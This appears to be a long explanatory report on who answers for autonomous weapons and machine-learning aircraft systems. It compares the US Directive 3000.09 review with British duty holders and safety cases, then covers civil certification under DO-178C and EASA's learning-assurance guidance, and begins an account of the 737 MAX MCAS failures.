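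The survey doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some may not be weapons. The tenets come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that memo from a binding instruction. But for an autonomous weapon, monitoring is a condition of the second approval, and a team that doesn't know who will do it can't show the officials that it meets that condition.

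### Waivers, and how often anyone uses the review

In urgent military need, any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The requirements for testing and legal review are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply. But no senior official would have to verify that the tests were done before the weapon was used in war.

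Congress has gradually required more reporting on this process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change. A later law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver.

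There appears to be no public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers. Senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The committees should learn the number of approvals from the annual reports, but outsiders can't judge whether the review is strict or whether many weapons go through it. Even a low number would be hard to interpret, because it might mean that few such weapons exist or that the services prefer to design weapons that don't need the review.

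### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the stated purpose as keeping pace with rapidly evolving technology. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the Pentagon hadn't released a new version by late September, and none seems to have become public since.

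Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the revision changes, or be sure that the Pentagon hasn't finished it. The Pentagon doesn't always announce such changes. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Even if it revised the directive without publishing the new version, it would have to tell the defence committees.

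The targeting doctrine suggests that the department expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A system that initiates attacks this way is an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive and needs the senior review unless it is exempt. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements could be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future.

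In Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable from a draft UN text, IANS reports, citing the Washington Post. They also removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This is weak evidence about the Pentagon's 2023 directive, because a government can reject an international rule and keep a similar one at home. But the directive requires confidence that weapons "function as anticipated", so its revision will show whether the Pentagon still accepts roughly the same requirement for predictability and reliability that US diplomats rejected in Geneva.

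Analysts disagree about how much needs to change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A program that only recommends targets to people may fall outside the directive, which doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons.

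CSIS has a point about target selection. The Washington Post has reported that the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one every minute and a half, though many people may have been checking them at once. If operators approve a computer's suggestions at that pace, a weapon that strikes those targets still counts as semi-autonomous, even though the operators have exercised very little judgment.

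AI companies can also limit what the military does with their products, at least for a time. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says that the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", and that its policy now requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that policy, the limits on use would come from the law and the Pentagon's own directives, so the wording of Directive 3000.09 matters more.

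Congress could also write limits into law, and the annual defence bill is the usual place for them. But the House and Senate still hadn't agreed on a bill by mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If they don't pass one by 3 January 2027, the current bills expire and a new Congress has to start again.

### Britain's duty holders

British military aviation places responsibility for accidents on duty holders, commanders who are personally accountable for the safe operation of particular aircraft. There are usually three levels. A delivery duty holder, such as the commander of an air station, oversees daily flying. An operating duty holder oversees a larger force, and the senior duty holder is the head of the service.

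Each duty holder has to keep the risk to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP comes from British safety law and means reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A duty holder who can't meet both conditions has to stop the flying or refer the risk upwards, if necessary to ministers.

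ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) requires more than meeting a target. If a drone already meets its permitted crash rate but a cheap second navigation receiver would halve that rate, a British duty holder should still fit the receiver. Under Directive 3000.09's definition of minimising failures, the American officials could leave it off if they considered the existing risk acceptable.

The duty holder rarely has the time or expertise to examine the software herself. She relies on a safety case prepared with help from engineers, the manufacturer and the people who operate the aircraft, and she should be able to follow its argument.

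### A safety case for a drone that has to stay over its range

In a hypothetical example, a survey drone flies over a military range with houses beyond the boundary. Nobody can verify its mission software, which uses machine learning. The main claim of its safety case is that the drone will come down outside the boundary no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, provided it stays below 300 metres, flies in winds of up to 15 metres per second, and runs the software version the engineers tested.

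The argument is that the mission software doesn't have to be trustworthy because the drone has runtime assurance. A separate monitor cuts the engine and opens a parachute when the drone crosses a line 1,000 metres inside the boundary.

To check that 1,000 metres is enough, the engineers work out the worst case. The drone flies at 30 metres per second, so with a 15-metre-per-second tailwind it covers 45 metres of ground each second. Its measured position may be wrong by 10 metres. The monitor takes one second to react, which adds 45 metres, and the parachute takes two seconds to open, which adds at most another 90 metres. The drone then takes 50 seconds to sink from 300 metres at 6 metres per second, and the wind carries it another 750 metres in that time. The total is 895 metres, which leaves a margin of 105 metres.

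The whole case needs several supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The drone crosses the inner line no more than once in 100 flight hours | 300 flight hours without a crossing | New software, or a mission closer to the edge |
| The protection fails no more than once in 1,000 crossings | 3,000 varied crossings without a failure, with the real monitor connected to a simulator | A fault that the simulator leaves out |
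| The drone lands within 1,000 metres of the inner line | The calculation, checked by parachute drops in wind | A stronger wind or a slower descent |
| The monitor knows where the drone is | A separate satellite navigation receiver, and tests in which losing the signal opens the parachute | A false signal that the receiver accepts |

If the first two claims are true, the drone gets past its protection no more than once in 100,000 flight hours (100 × 1,000). By the 3/r rule, the evidence for each claim gives 95 per cent confidence. The chance of being misled about at least one of them is at most 10 per cent, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 90 per cent.

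This case contains a mistake, although every figure in the evidence column is correct. The second claim covers the whole protection system, including the parachute, but the simulated crossings tested only the monitor. If the engineers have dropped the real parachute 100 times without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 100. The drone could then leave the range once in about 3,300 hours, roughly 30 times as often as the limit allows. To fix this, the engineers could find a parachute with a long service record, add a second parachute or make a weaker claim.

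If the wind is only 2 metres per second stronger, at 17 metres per second, the total distance rises to 1,001 metres and the drone could land outside the boundary. Somebody therefore has to measure the wind and have the authority to cancel the flight. The duty holder should know who that is and how little extra wind would use up the spare distance.

### What the Nimrod Review found

A safety case can become paperwork that people write to confirm a conclusion they have already reached. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the background for the government, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct, and that design changes made decades earlier had created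 the danger.

The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. The project team later classed the risk of fire from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ endorsed the work without examining it properly.

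Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it couldn't rule out a rare and catastrophic fire. It also led people to treat the safety case as a formality, so they didn't look hard at the one place where fuel and a hot duct could meet.

Leveson, the developer of STPA, objects more broadly that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. With the invented drone, an engineer who wanted to reach one in 100,000 would be pleased with 3,000 successful tests and might not ask whether any of them included the parachute.

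Safety cases still have some value after Nimrod, because a written argument gives a critic something to challenge. Haddon-Cave could identify exactly where the Nimrod safety case had failed. But the people who wrote it, the customer and the independent adviser all benefited from finishing it. A critic whose job is to find false claims, and who loses nothing if the aircraft is delayed, would be more useful than another signature.

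### Reforms after Nimrod

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong, but the ministry kept the old name.

He also found that responsibility for airworthiness had become spread so widely that it was hard to say who held it. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. The ministry also introduced duty holders so that one identifiable person would be accountable for each aircraft's risks. The authority later became part of the Defence Safety Authority.

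The Watchkeeper crashes, which all happened after 2010, show the limits of the reforms. Lieutenant General Felton's complaint about how poorly people understood the drone is a reminder that making a commander answer for a machine doesn't give her the knowledge to judge it. But the public knows about his complaint because an authority inside the ministry investigated the crashes and criticised the ministry, as Haddon-Cave wanted an independent regulator to be able to do.

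### Dependable AI and its senior officers

In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a policy specifically for AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It sets out how teams should apply the ministry's five AI principles, from planning through to use. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

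Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is responsible for making sure its AI work follows the policy. The officer oversees many projects, from office software to weapons, while a duty holder is responsible for particular aircraft. For the hypothetical drone, the officer might ask whether the team had recorded where its training data came from and whether operators understood what the software couldn't do. The duty holder would still decide whether the drone was safe enough to fly.

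This arrangement could catch problems that a safety case misses, such as a network trained without any data from the range in snow. But it could recreate the uncertainty that Haddon-Cave criticised. A duty holder may take the officer's approval to mean that the AI works, when the officer has checked only that the team followed the policy.

In 2022 the British ministry said that it would be unacceptable for an AI-enabled weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording is about as flexible as "appropriate" in the American directive. Britain also reviews the legality of new weapons, as the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires.

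### What does each person answer for?

| Person | What he or she answers for | When |
|---|---|---|
| US under secretaries and vice chairman | Approving the weapon after checking human judgment, safety, testing and law | Before formal development and before fielding |
| US deputy secretary of defense | Waiving that review | In urgent military need |
| US service secretary | Designing and testing the weapon, and certifying that its operators have had the necessary training | Throughout development and use |
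| UK duty holder | Keeping the risk to life tolerable and ALARP | As long as the aircraft flies under his or her command |
| UK Responsible AI Senior Officer | Seeing that the organisation's AI work follows JSP 936 | Throughout the AI's life |

If an armed uncrewed jet loses control and crashes into a village, a British investigator knows which duty holder accepted that risk and can ask to see the safety case. Under Directive 3000.09, the American officials answer mainly for the jet's use of force, while the service's own safety and airworthiness process covers the risk of an ordinary crash.

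If the jet shoots down a friendly aircraft, responsibility is clearer under the American arrangement, provided the jet went through senior review. The directive's stated purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, and three people approved the weapon knowing this. Responsibility is more divided in Britain, where the duty holder accepts the risks of flying the jet, lawyers review the weapon, and an operational commander decides how to use it.

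Requiring three approvals lets any one official stop a weapon. But if something goes wrong, each of them can say that the other two agreed, and by then all three may have left office. A duty holder can't spread the blame as easily. She also has a reason to be too cautious, since she may have to defend a death in court but not a lost opportunity. The Pentagon has tried to correct for this kind of caution in counter-drone defence by telling commanders, in a September 2026 memo, to weigh the risk of delay as well (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). When the military need is great, British duty holders can refer a risk upwards to someone who can judge that need.

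The two arrangements could be combined. Three officials are well placed to decide whether the country should have a weapon that chooses its own targets, but they can't follow it through monthly software updates. A duty holder can, if the contractor gives her the data and she has the power to ground the weapon. If an American weapon passed the senior review, the directive already requires the owning service to monitor it after fielding, but not to name one person who must stop using it when the evidence changes.

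## How is civil aircraft software certified, and where does machine learning not fit?

Civil authorities certify aircraft software mainly by checking how engineers developed it. The engineers trace every line of code to a written requirement, and the more dangerous a failure would be, the more checks they have to make. A neural network doesn't fit this method, because nobody writes the lines that make it recognise a runway. European and American regulators are working on additional methods, which so far mostly cover functions whose failure wouldn't destroy the aircraft.

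### From a hazard to a design assurance level

Suppose a company wants to certify a system that lands airliners in fog. The system measures the aircraft's height with two radio altimeters, follows a radio beam to the runway and raises the nose just before touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare.

The company's engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, following ARP4761A, a safety assessment guide from the standards body SAE International. They list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its effect. The class determines the design assurance level, which is how rigorously they must develop the software and electronics. AIA, the American aerospace trade association, explains that the highest level is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

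| Worst effect | Example for the landing system | Level | Objectives in DO-178C, the software standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft crashes and many people die | The flare comes too late, and the pilots can't see the ground | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few people die, or the crew can barely cope | The system disconnects without warning just above the runway | B | 69 |
| Major: the crew have much more to do, and some people may be hurt | The system gives up early with a clear warning, and the pilots have to climb away | C | 62 |
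| Minor: the crew have slightly more to do | A status light fails | D | 26 |
| None | The maintenance log misses a landing | E | 0 |

A late flare is dangerous because an airliner flying at 70 metres per second down a three-degree slope sinks about 3.7 metres every second. A flare that should start at 15 metres but comes two seconds late starts below 8 metres.

The engineers then follow ARP4754B, a guide to developing whole systems, to turn the hazards into requirements and divide those requirements between hardware and software. They might require the flare to start within 0.2 seconds of the aircraft reaching 15 metres, and allow 0.1 seconds for the altimeters and electronics and 0.1 seconds for the software. Redundancy can lower the level required. If two independent computers would both have to go wrong before the aircraft crashed, the engineers may be able to develop both to level B instead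 of level A.

Engineers follow DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronics, such as custom chips. DO-254 is meant to prevent design mistakes, which chips can contain just as software can. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) also lists DO-200B, a data standard that would apply to a database of runway positions.

These standards are recommendations, but both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as a way of meeting their rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain this in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A company can use another method if it persuades the authority to accept it.

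Once the parts exist, the engineers test the software, then the computer, then the aircraft, and update the safety assessment to match what they built. The authority, or company staff it has delegated the work to, reviews the evidence. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues note in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that this can take years.

### Four tests for two lines of code

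One requirement for the landing software might be: "Start the flare when the aircraft is below 15 metres and at least one altimeter is valid." A programmer could write it like this:

```
if height < 15 and (altimeter_1_ok or altimeter_2_ok):
    start_flare()
```

A reviewer can trace these lines to the requirement, and the requirement to the hazard of a late flare. If she finds a line that no requirement explains, such as a leftover debugging command, she can have it removed before it does something unexpected in flight.

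The testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. At level C, the tests have to run every statement at least once, which a single test at 10 metres with both altimeters working does. At level B, every decision also has to come out both true and false, so the testers add a test at 20 metres, where the flare shouldn't start.

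Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or" between the two altimeters. Both tests would still pass, but the aircraft wouldn't flare if one altimeter failed.

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage. The testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

| Test | Below 15 metres? | Altimeter 1 valid? | Altimeter 2 valid? | Should the flare start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
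| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in the first altimeter, and tests 3 and 4 only in the second. The code with the mistyped "and" fails test 1. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions. For those ten conditions, this kind of coverage could need as few as 11.

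Full coverage doesn't show that the requirement is right. If the flare should have started at 20 metres, the code would pass all four tests and the aircraft would still land too hard. The computer in the Watchkeeper drone that crashed in 2014 worked as designed but not as intended. Coverage adds a check for code that the requirements don't explain. If the tests don't run a line, someone has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

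### What does a weight of 0.37 do?

Suppose the company now wants to land at airports that have no radio beam. Its engineers fit a camera and train a neural network to find the runway in each image. Most of the network's work happens in code like this:

```
for W, b in layers:
    x = maximum(0, W @ x + b)
```

Here x starts as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies x by a table of numbers, W, adds more numbers, b, and replaces negative results with zero. The numbers in W and b are the network's weights, and there may be millions of them. During training, a computer adjusts them until the network does well on images that people have labelled.

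A reviewer can trace these two lines to a requirement to run the network. But the network's weights determine whether it finds the runway, and nobody can say which requirement a weight of 0.37 in the third layer satisfies. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) makes the same point about traceability. It is a presentation by the committee that is writing a machine learning standard for SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics.

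Part of the requirement for a neural network is in its training data. Engineers can write "find the runway", but nobody can define in words which arrangements of pixels are a runway, so they give the network labelled photographs. If none of the photographs shows a snow-covered runway, the network has no instruction about snow, even though nobody decided to leave it out.

Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single image can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Testers could instead record which units output zero for each image, but a network with only 100 such units has up to 2^100 (about 10^30) patterns of zeros. Even covering every pattern wouldn't show that the network had detected the runway.

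The hazard assessment at the start of the process relies on methods such as fault trees, which can miss dangerous interactions between parts that are each working correctly. Lanzi and colleagues think machine learning may worsen this weakness, particularly when it takes over tasks that people used to do.

### Deterministic and still unpredictable

The neural networks that the first standard from EUROCAE's WG-114 committee will cover are usually deterministic. Yet people often say that authorities can't certify neural networks because they are non-deterministic. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) contrasts standards that assume deterministic behaviour with AI that is "adaptive and non-deterministic", and even EUROCAE's *WG-114* page describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic.

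A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. A trained network with frozen weights does the same multiplications every time, so the same image gives the same answer. The answer can still vary if the system chooses partly at random, or if the processor adds numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, but engineers can avoid both. A network that keeps learning in flight would also change its answers. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, and is starting with the frozen kind.

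A frozen network can still be unpredictable on images it hasn't seen. Suppose the landing network trained only on runways 45 metres wide and learned to judge distance by how wide the runway looks. At 1,500 metres, such a runway spans 0.03 radians of the camera's view. A 30-metre runway spans the same angle at 1,000 metres, so the network would report 1,500 metres every time it processed that image. On a three-degree approach, the aircraft would be about 52 metres above the runway, while the network's estimate would imply 79 metres.

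Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because it responds consistently to inputs like those it trained on. That is fair for 45-metre runways, but engineers may not know which features the network relies on, so they may not know which new images count as similar. An engineer can read the line of flare code and know what will happen at 14 metres without running it.

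### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's answer is learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper, which sets out what the agency expects from applicants, defines this as planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust, meaning it should keep working properly despite small disturbances.

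For the landing network, the engineers would first define the operating domain. They might limit it to paved runways 30 to 60 metres wide, in daylight, with at least two kilometres' visibility. EASA distinguishes the domain of the whole system from the domain of the learned component, and the second needs more detail. For example, it might include only images taken with a clean camera and with the Sun at least ten degrees from the runway in the image.

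They then collect data that represents this domain. If they distinguish four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, three runway widths and five surfaces, there are 240 combinations, and a collection of 50,000 photographs may still contain none of wet concrete at dusk. People have to label the images correctly, and the engineers have to check the labels. They divide the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set that they keep for the end. Reserving whole airports for the test set is better than selecting images at random, because a network trained on other images of the same airport may do well by recognising the hills behind the runway.

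During training, the engineers record the data, settings and software so they can explain how they produced each version. When they are satisfied, they freeze the weights. EASA's guidance focuses on this offline method and largely leaves out networks that learn by trial and error, although the agency has since proposed to cover them.

Verification starts with the test set. EASA asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the network could do on new data. Hoeffding's inequality gives one simple limit. With n independent test images, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than d is at most e^(−2nd²). For 95 per cent confidence, n must be about 1.5/d². If the network misses the runway in 1 per cent of 15,000 images, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 2 per cent. Narrowing the margin from one percentage point to a tenth of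 a point would take about 1.5 million images.

This limit holds only when different kinds of images occur in the same proportions as in the test set. The test images also have to be independent, so 15,000 frames from 100 landings count for much less than 15,000 independent images. The testers then look for weaknesses, for example by adding glare or raindrops to see how much the network's output changes.

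The engineers also have to check the network that will fly. They may have trained it on powerful computers and then rounded its weights so that it fits on the aircraft's smaller computer. Under EASA's guidance, they have to show that this conversion hasn't made the network worse. If they later change the aircraft's processor, they have to work out which earlier checks to repeat.

In service, the airline and the manufacturer monitor how the network performs and whether its inputs are changing. For example, an infrared camera may not detect LED runway lights as well as the filament lamps they replace, so an airport that changes its lights could make the network less reliable even if the aircraft stays the same. Software can also warn when an image differs too much from the training data. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that makes camera-based flight systems, considers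 such detection for a network that spots other aircraft.

EASA also wants explanations suited to each user. An engineer investigating a bad landing might want a map of the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. A pilot at 60 metres has about 16 seconds before touchdown, so a plain warning that the network can't find the runway would be more useful. The agency accepts that it may be impossible to explain the network fully, and expects other protection against the remaining risk. Runtime assurance could provide some of it.

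### EASA's levels and its unfinished rules

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has.

| Level | Who decides and acts? | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI helps, but a person decides and acts | The network outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | The AI can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it | The network guides the aircraft down while the pilot watches |
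| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely | The aircraft lands itself, and someone on the ground can step in |
| 3B | The AI has full authority, and nobody supervises it | The aircraft lands itself without supervision |

The agency also lists a level 0, for AI that processes information without a direct link to a decision.

These levels are easy to confuse with design assurance levels, which depend on the consequences of a failure. An outline on a display is only level 1 AI, but a pilot relying on it in fog could crash if it is in the wrong place, so the outline might need design assurance level A.

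According to the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain nothing at design assurance level A or B. Components that learned from unlabelled data are limited to level D. A network that could crash the aircraft in fog is therefore ruled out for now, but one that helps a pilot in clear weather might qualify. EASA gives lack of experience as a reason, and says methods of meeting some of its harder objectives don't exist yet. It later published the results of MLEAP, a two-year project to find concrete methods.

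The concept paper isn't law, but EASA can make it binding on a project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition based on the rules for small aeroplanes, requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that systems that warn of runway overruns were likely to come first. But a paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation regulators in September 2026 lists the agency's recent work on AI without mentioning an approval.

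The permanent rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA hadn't published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In September, AVweb described that proposal as still to come.

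The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June, and consultation ended on 12 August. The draft covers level 3 and networks that learn by trial and error. It gives companies an early idea of what EASA might ask for, but it doesn't mean that an unsupervised aircraft is close to approval.

### A standard that both sides could accept

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. Its standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, would work alongside the existing standards. Engineers would specify, train and verify the learned component under the new standard, then implement it as ordinary software under DO-178C or ordinary electronics under DO-254. They would also have to check that the implemented network performs as well as the trained one.

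The first issue will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled data, up to design assurance level C. It would again exclude the fog-landing network. Members submitted about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting reports on using the standard and on trial-and-error learning are due in mid-2027.

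The delay matters most in Europe, because EASA had hoped to use the standard in its rulemaking. If EASA finishes its rules first, companies will have requirements but no agreed standard for meeting them.

### The American and British approaches

The FAA prefers to learn from actual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance has seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The FAA wants to:

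- use existing aviation processes where they work
- make sure AI is safe, and use it to improve safety
- hold designers responsible instead of treating AI as a person
- distinguish frozen AI from AI that keeps learning
- start with narrow, less critical functions
- gain experience in lower-risk flying, such as experimental aircraft and drones
- rely on standards that industry and regulators develop together

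The roadmap doesn't set detailed certification rules. When an applicant proposes something new, the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show that it meets the rules, and record the agreement in an issue paper. The FAA also meets with engineers regularly to discuss what evidence it should ask for. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It evaluates verification methods and finds that people are still unsure how to certify functions like collision avoidance with confidence.

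American industry likes this approach. In its policy statement, AIA asks regulators to introduce new rules only where they find real gaps, and to begin with lower-risk uses. But an issue paper settles what evidence is needed for only one kind of application, so the next company may not know what to expect.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Building Trust in AI* (2024) sets out five broader principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The authority wants them to support public trust and guide future policy. They are a reasonable basis for regulation, but an engineer couldn't use them to decide, for example, how many runway images to collect.

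### A neural network that suggests a cruising height

At least one trial has applied the FAA's approach. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend the best cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Because a bad recommendation would have little effect on safety, the function is at design assurance level D.

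Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and process, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The resulting issue paper, project number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that being only one component of a larger system did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

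They don't give the network's size, its error rate or the number of tests, so outsiders can't judge how good the evidence was. One of the three, Cofer, also works for Collins. An approved issue paper is an agreement on the method but doesn't by itself approve a product.

The trial also avoided the hardest problems. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or traceability from source code to detailed requirements, which are two of the links that a neural network breaks. Collins and the FAA therefore showed that they could agree on evidence for a learned component, but they didn't show how to replace those links at level A.

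Replacing an existing algorithm probably made testing easier too, because Collins could compare the network with the original. For a network with six inputs, testing every combination of 20 values per input would take 64 million comparisons, or about 18 hours at 1,000 a second. A network that interprets photographs of runways can't be tested this way, because no algorithm gives the correct answer for every photograph.

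Daedalean has worked on a problem closer to the fog-landing example. The company says that in 2022 the FAA published a 140-page report on their joint research into neural networks that guide small aircraft to a runway. The report is research and does not constitute approval.

### Can a good process produce a bad network?

The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that it focuses too much on how engineers develop a network and too little on the network itself. Suppose two engineers use the same data and settings and keep the same records, but start training from different random weights. Both networks find the runway in 99 per cent of test images. One misses a scattering of blurred photographs, while the other misses nearly every runway with trees on both sides. The second network is much more dangerous at some airports, but the evidence about the development process is the same for both.

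The FAA therefore wants applicants to set requirements for the finished network and show that it meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics the FAA has in mind, including the expected error, the confidence in each answer, how much the answer changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data covers all valid inputs. For the landing network, the engineers might have to show that a 5 per cent change in brightness never shifts the estimated position of the runway by more than a metre.

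It is reasonable to ask for more direct evidence about a neural network than about conventional software. Supporters of the draft standard can point out that DO-178C is also largely about process, and that the FAA has accepted it for years. But a reviewer of conventional software can check whether the process produced what it should have by reading the code and tracing it to a requirement, which she can't do with a network's table of weights.

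Tests of the finished network also depend on the process used to develop it. A 1 per cent error rate means little if the test images came from the same airports as the training images, or if the engineers tried 50 networks on the test set and kept the best. Nobody can interpret the result without examining how the engineers collected and divided the data. The committee describes the draft standard as performance-based, and besides following a process, engineers have to verify the trained model against its requirements.

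In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford describes the Collins project and says engineers should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. That works well if they can measure the behaviour closely enough. For a major failure, the usual target is about one in 100,000 flight hours, which a long test programme could demonstrate. Neither testing nor a good process is enough at present for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, so it makes sense to keep learned components out of them or add a simpler safeguard.

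Researchers have proposed assessing a system by three overarching properties instead of a fixed list of activities. Developers would have to show that they defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra it does is harmless. This would let a company choose evidence that suits a neural network. But the third property is particularly hard to show, because nobody can list everything unnecessary that a network has learned.

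Until EASA and the FAA agree, a company that wants to sell its landing system in both Europe and the United States may have to prepare both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep useful systems out of aircraft. They recommend joint trials and mutual recognition of approvals, so that the company needn't present the same evidence twice. The company would still need evidence about both the data and the finished network, because the results from one are hard to interpret without the other.

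## What happens when a regulator relies on the manufacturer's own assessment?

A regulator that relies on a manufacturer's own safety assessment can approve a dangerous design without understanding it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules, so the case is evidence about institutions rather than artificial intelligence.

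### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during early design that these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined the design in 2019. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the reading was still high five seconds later. Because a broken sensor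 may keep reading high, MCAS could repeat this for the rest of the flight.

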